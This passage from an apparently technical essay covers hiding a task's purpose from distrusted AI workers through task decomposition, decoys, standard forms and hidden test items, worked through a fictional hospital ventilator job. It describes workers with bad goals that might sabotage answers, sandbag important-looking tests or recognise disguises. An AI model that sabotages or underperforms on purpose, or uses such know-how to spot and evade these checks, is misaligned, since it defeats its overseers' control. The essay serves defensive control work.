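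Developers have begun to address honesty toward models, though not specifically for decomposed subtasks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and the character it wants them to have, including honesty. Anthropic says it wants future models to see the document as an honest and sincere attempt to explain their situation and the company's motives. Leaving out a subtask's purpose is easier to reconcile with that aim than inventing a false one. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and a model that accepts oversight might accept working without context for the same reason.

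The reason to conceal a subtask's purpose is that a developer can't yet tell which models deserve trust, and a worker with bad goals could use the purpose to choose its target. People also accept not being told something when they understand why. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the patients agree to this beforehand. A developer could similarly tell its models that they will sometimes work on parts of a job without knowing its purpose, and that some of the details may be fictional.

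Telling worker models about the practice would weaken the protection somewhat if the disguise depended on the worker believing a false story. It would weaken it much less if the subtasks used a standard form, which can hide the purpose even from a worker that knows how the method works. Keeping the practice secret is also risky, because models may learn about it anyway. A model that has learned to expect invented contexts may not believe a real one when the decomposer needs it to, for example when the authority explains that patients will die if the answer is late.

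## Choosing and combining the techniques for one task

A decomposer seldom needs every technique for every subtask. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that no single approach to protecting prompts suits all uses. It compares tools by the protection they guarantee, answer quality, efficiency, adaptability to different fields and ease of use. The table below makes a similar comparison.

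| Technique | What it hides | What stays visible | Guarantee | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the subtask locally | Everything | Nothing, unless the answer goes into a later subtask | Complete | Weaker answers | The local model can't do it |
| Removing details | Names, figures, incidental facts | The operation and often the context | None | Lost context | The remaining details reveal the purpose together |
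| Paraphrasing | Some telltale wording | The meaning | None | Small changes in meaning | A synonym keeps the clue |
| Standard form | Clues in the wording | The meaning, including the operation | Leaks no more than the original, if the converter sees only the subtask | Designing the forms | An important detail fits no field |
| Restating as another problem | Context and operation | The structure of the new problem | None | Several times the tokens | The answer doesn't convert back correctly |
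| Decoys | Which request is real | The real request | One in *n* at best, if all *n* requests are equally plausible | *n* times the calls | The decoys stand out |
| Random assignment and order | Clues in who gets what, and when | The content of each piece | Depends on who shares information | Delay | Workers or server logs combine the pieces |
| Random choice from a fixed list | Which option suits the secret | The list | A limit for any observer, which weakens with each use | Unsuitable requests | The privacy budget is too large to matter |
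| Masked arithmetic | The numbers | The operation | Mathematical, if helpers don't share what they see | Works only for some calculations | Helpers compare numbers |
| Encrypted inference | The prompt, from the operator | The prompt, to the model | Cryptographic | Thousands of times slower | A distrusted model still learns the purpose |
| Secure hardware | The prompt, from the operator | The prompt, to the model | Trust in the manufacturer | Special servers | Timing or other side channels leak information |

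### A working order

For most jobs, a decomposer can work in this order:

1. Decide who the observer is and whether to hide the context, the operation or both.
2. Keep the most revealing subtasks.
3. Remove details that the worker doesn't need.
4. Put what is left into a standard form.
5. Restate subtasks whose structure allows it.
6. Add decoys if the observer still guesses too well.
7. Set a policy for subtasks that repeat.
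8. Test the whole transcript.
9. Measure how much worse the answers have become.

The decomposer applies the disguises roughly in order of how many tokens they use, starting with the fewest. It repeats the guessing test after each one and stops changing a subtask once the guess rate is low enough. Stopping then saves tokens and also protects the answers, because each further change could cause the worker to misunderstand the subtask.

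Choosing techniques starts with identifying the observer, because a detail may be safe with one worker and dangerous with another. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested 485 scenarios in which AI agents passed private details to one another during ordinary teamwork. Their filter checks who will receive a detail before deciding whether to remove it. It reduced unauthorized disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, close to the 28.3% achieved by removing every detail the software detected. But it preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% when every detected detail was removed. A decomposer should therefore edit each subtask for the worker that will receive it, instead of applying one list of forbidden words to the whole job.

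The decomposer should keep a subtask where it can and disguise only what it has to send, because a subtask it never sends leaks nothing. Agyemang and colleagues recommend a similar order: answer locally where possible, redact and rephrase the rest, use secure hardware when a text identifies someone by implication, and refuse if none of these is good enough. Their numerical rule for choosing among these is too optimistic because it counts only details that survive word for word. It gives a leak rate of at most 0.5% for implied identities after local answering, redaction and rephrasing, but in their small test that checked meaning instead, all the rephrased texts still identified their subjects.

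The best way to treat a detail depends on how much the answer needs it. Yang, Iqbal and colleagues had a model rate the importance of 7,911 sensitive details in chatbot requests. Deleting the most important third hurt the answers about four to five times as much as deleting the least important third. Their system learned to delete incidental details, such as passwords in pasted code, to generalize background, such as the user's role, and to add decoys when the question was about the detail itself. A distrusted worker can sabotage the decoys too, so the decomposer would do better to restate such a question or not send it to that worker.

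Decoys come late because their cost grows with the number of fake versions, as *SharedRequest* (2026) points out. The decomposer should also finish rewriting the real subtask first, because the rewritten version determines what the decoys have to look like.

### How the techniques interfere with one another

If the decomposer puts the real subtask into a standard form but writes the decoys as ordinary questions, anyone can pick out the real one. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, AI attackers found the real question 65% of the time when the defense only replaced names by rule, and 22.5% of the time when the decoys matched it in vagueness and style. A standard form makes this matching easier because the decoy generator only has to fill in the same fields.

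Tests of decoys need a fair baseline. *Distortion Search* reports that four simple classifiers distinguished real web searches from TrackMeNot's fake ones with 72–84% accuracy. But about 72% of the searches were real, so a program that labeled every search as real would have matched the two weakest classifiers.

Heavy rewriting makes the answer harder to convert back. *PAAC* (2026) restores placeholders with a simple search-and-replace program, and notes that when a system rewrites the whole prompt, a local model has to reinterpret the answer and may lose information. This problem is probably worst for the subtasks that most need a disguise. Agyemang and colleagues' program rejected rephrasings that had lost too many technical terms. It rejected 1.4% of rephrasings of ordinary personal data and 16.5% of rephrasings of texts with implied identities.

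When the decomposer combines several changes, it also has to undo them in the right order. Suppose it replaces the hospitals' names, sorts the hospitals by the size of their requests, divides the amounts by ten and turns the problem into a search for the shortest path. It must then read the amounts from the path, multiply them by ten, restore the original order and finally restore the names. If each of these four conversions is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 92% of the time.

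Repetition can undo a disguise that works once, because each new version may give the observer another clue. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how Google handled this problem when collecting statistics from Chrome users. Suppose a program reports a yes-or-no answer truthfully 75% of the time and reverses it otherwise. If it makes a new random choice for each of 100 reports and 75 of them are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is about $10^{-24}$. RAPPOR instead randomizes the answer once, stores the result, and adds fresh noise to it for each report. An observer who averages many reports can recover only the stored result, which may be wrong. The fresh noise makes it harder to recognize reports from the same user.

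A decomposer could likewise keep one private disguise for a secret and vary only harmless details, such as the order of the sites. This works less well when the secret changes predictably. *RAPPOR* gives the example of reporting your age in days every day, and suggests stopping after a set number of reports or adding much more noise. A ventilator stock that falls every day poses the same problem. For labels, *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) recommends a new set of placeholders for each session or task.

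Follow-up questions can also reveal a purpose that the first question hid well. *Loose Lips* (2026) measured how much private information AI models revealed in conversations of different lengths. The models revealed the most per turn in the first turn or two, but a six-turn conversation revealed up to three times as many distinct details as a single turn. Information can also leak outside the questions and answers. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a study of two-agent systems in which checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations, because agents also leaked information in their messages to each other and in shared memory.

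### The hospital job from start to finish

The following job is an illustration, and all its figures are fictional. The health authority wants help from a strong AI model that it distrusts. It starts a fresh copy for each subtask, so no worker sees two subtasks. It wants to hide the context, because a worker with bad goals could do more harm if it knew that patients depended on the answer. It doesn't mind a worker knowing that it is dividing or scheduling something. The ten subtasks are:

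1. Rank twelve ward reports by urgency.
2. Forecast next week's demand at each hospital.
3. Divide 60 ventilators by priority.
4. Plan the delivery routes.
5. Assign nurses to shifts.
6. Check the orders against the stock.
7. Write a program that repeats the division every day.
8. Draft a notice to the hospitals.
9. Compare two suppliers' prices.
10. Work out how to adjust the dose of oseltamivir, a flu drug, for patients with kidney failure.

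The decomposer makes up 100 similar jobs and shows each subtask separately to a second strong model, which knows how the disguises work. Without seeing a subtask, this model guesses "health care" 5% of the time. The authority will accept that guess up to 10% of the time for any one subtask. In the table, "good answers" is the share of answers, across all ten subtasks, that a trusted expert accepts, and the token counts include the decomposer's own tokens.

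| After this step | Subtasks sent | Average guess rate | Highest for one subtask | Good answers | Tokens per job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 10 | 96% | 100% | 95% | 40,000 | Go on |
| Keep four subtasks | 6 | 94% | 98% | 93% | 38,000 | Go on |
| Remove details | 6 | 41% | 70% | 92% | 45,000 | Go on |
| Use standard forms | 6 | 18% | 40% | 91% | 55,000 | Stop for routes and prices; restate three others |
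| Restate three subtasks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 87% | 120,000 | Take back the nurses' shifts |
| Take back the shifts | 5 | 9% | 22% | 90% | 100,000 | Add tests to the forecast |
| Add tests | 5 | 9% | 22% | 90% | 115,000 | Check follow-up questions |
| Include follow-up questions | 5 | 21% | 66% | 90% | 120,000 | Rewrite them |
| Rewrite follow-up questions | 5 | 9% | 22% | 90% | 120,000 | Stop |

The decomposer keeps the ward reports and the notice because they are full of medical details, the stock check because an ordinary program can do it, and the drug question because it has no good disguise. Standard forms bring the routes and prices down to 6% and 7%, so it changes those no further. It restates the ventilator division and the daily program as path problems, and the nurses' shifts as a problem of assigning jobs to machines. But the recovery map for the shifts omits the rule that nurses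 need rest after night work, and the share of good shift plans falls from 85% to 55%. The decomposer therefore makes the shift plan with its own scheduling software.

The guess rate for the demand forecast is still 22%, because its sharp winter rise looks like a flu season. Ordinary decoys wouldn't stop a distrusted worker from sabotaging the forecast, so the decomposer mixes each real forecast with four old ones whose outcomes it knows. It puts all five in the same form and gives each to a separate copy of the worker. The guess rate stays the same, but if the workers can't tell the old forecasts from the new one, four in five of the forecasts they might sabotage are tests.

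Checking the follow-up questions reveals a serious leak. When a delivery plan puts one site last, the decomposer objects that the site's intensive-care ward is full, and the guess rate for that subtask rises from 6% to 66%. The revised message, which says only that the site needs its delivery before noon, goes to a fresh copy along with the whole subtask.

At the end, the share of good answers is five percentage points lower, the job takes three times as many tokens, and the average guess rate is 9%. If the five workers' guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of them guesses the context is 39%, compared with 23% for blind guessing. If the authority also kept the forecast, that chance would fall to 22%. The authority repeats the job daily. Because no worker sees two days' subtasks, it keeps the same forms but changes the site labels. If it were hiding the job from the server's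 operator instead, it would have to test all the subtasks together, because one exposed subtask could explain the rest.

### The question about the drug

The decomposer has to name oseltamivir to ask about its dose, and the name suggests flu. It has several options:

- Ask a pharmacist or use a local drug reference. This reveals nothing to the worker and is the best choice here.
- Ask a general question about how kidney failure affects drug doses, then apply the answer locally. This hides the drug but not the medical context, and a general answer may be unsafe for a particular drug.
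- Ask about ten drugs. This can hide which one matters from an operator, but every question is still about medicine.
- Use secure hardware. This hides the question from the operator but not from the model.
- Send the question openly to a worker that gets nothing else from the job, and check the answer against published guidance. The worker learns that the question is medical but not that anyone is rationing ventilators.

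If none of these is acceptable, the authority shouldn't ask the question.

### Signs that a disguise is failing

Some signs appear in the worker's answers:

- The worker uses a word that the decomposer never sent, such as "patients" or "beds".
- It refuses, adds a safety warning or asks who will use the answer.
- It describes the subtask as a test or the story as a disguise.
- It makes more mistakes on tests that look important than on equally difficult ones that look routine.

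The decomposer's own records may show other signs, such as the local reviewer rejecting more messages or follow-up questions getting longer and more specific. If a simple classifier can separate real subtasks from decoys by their length, timing or wording, an observer probably can too. The release of a stronger model or a public description of the method is also a reason to repeat the guessing test on old transcripts.

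Someone who knows the real job needs to read a sample of the outgoing subtasks, because a long list of edits isn't evidence that the disguise works. The system built by Yang, Iqbal and colleagues failed to hide the user's profile in 17.5% of requests, although it had changed an average of three details in each, because the observer could work out the profile from what was left. An edit log also omits any details that the filter failed to detect, and these were involved in 95.5% of the remaining disclosures in Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests.

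When a disguise fails, the decomposer should stop sending that kind of subtask until it has found what revealed the purpose. If the observer is a worker with no memory, the decomposer can then try a better disguise on a fresh copy. But an operator keeps the old messages, and a new version of the same subtask may only give it another clue, so the decomposer may have to finish the job itself.
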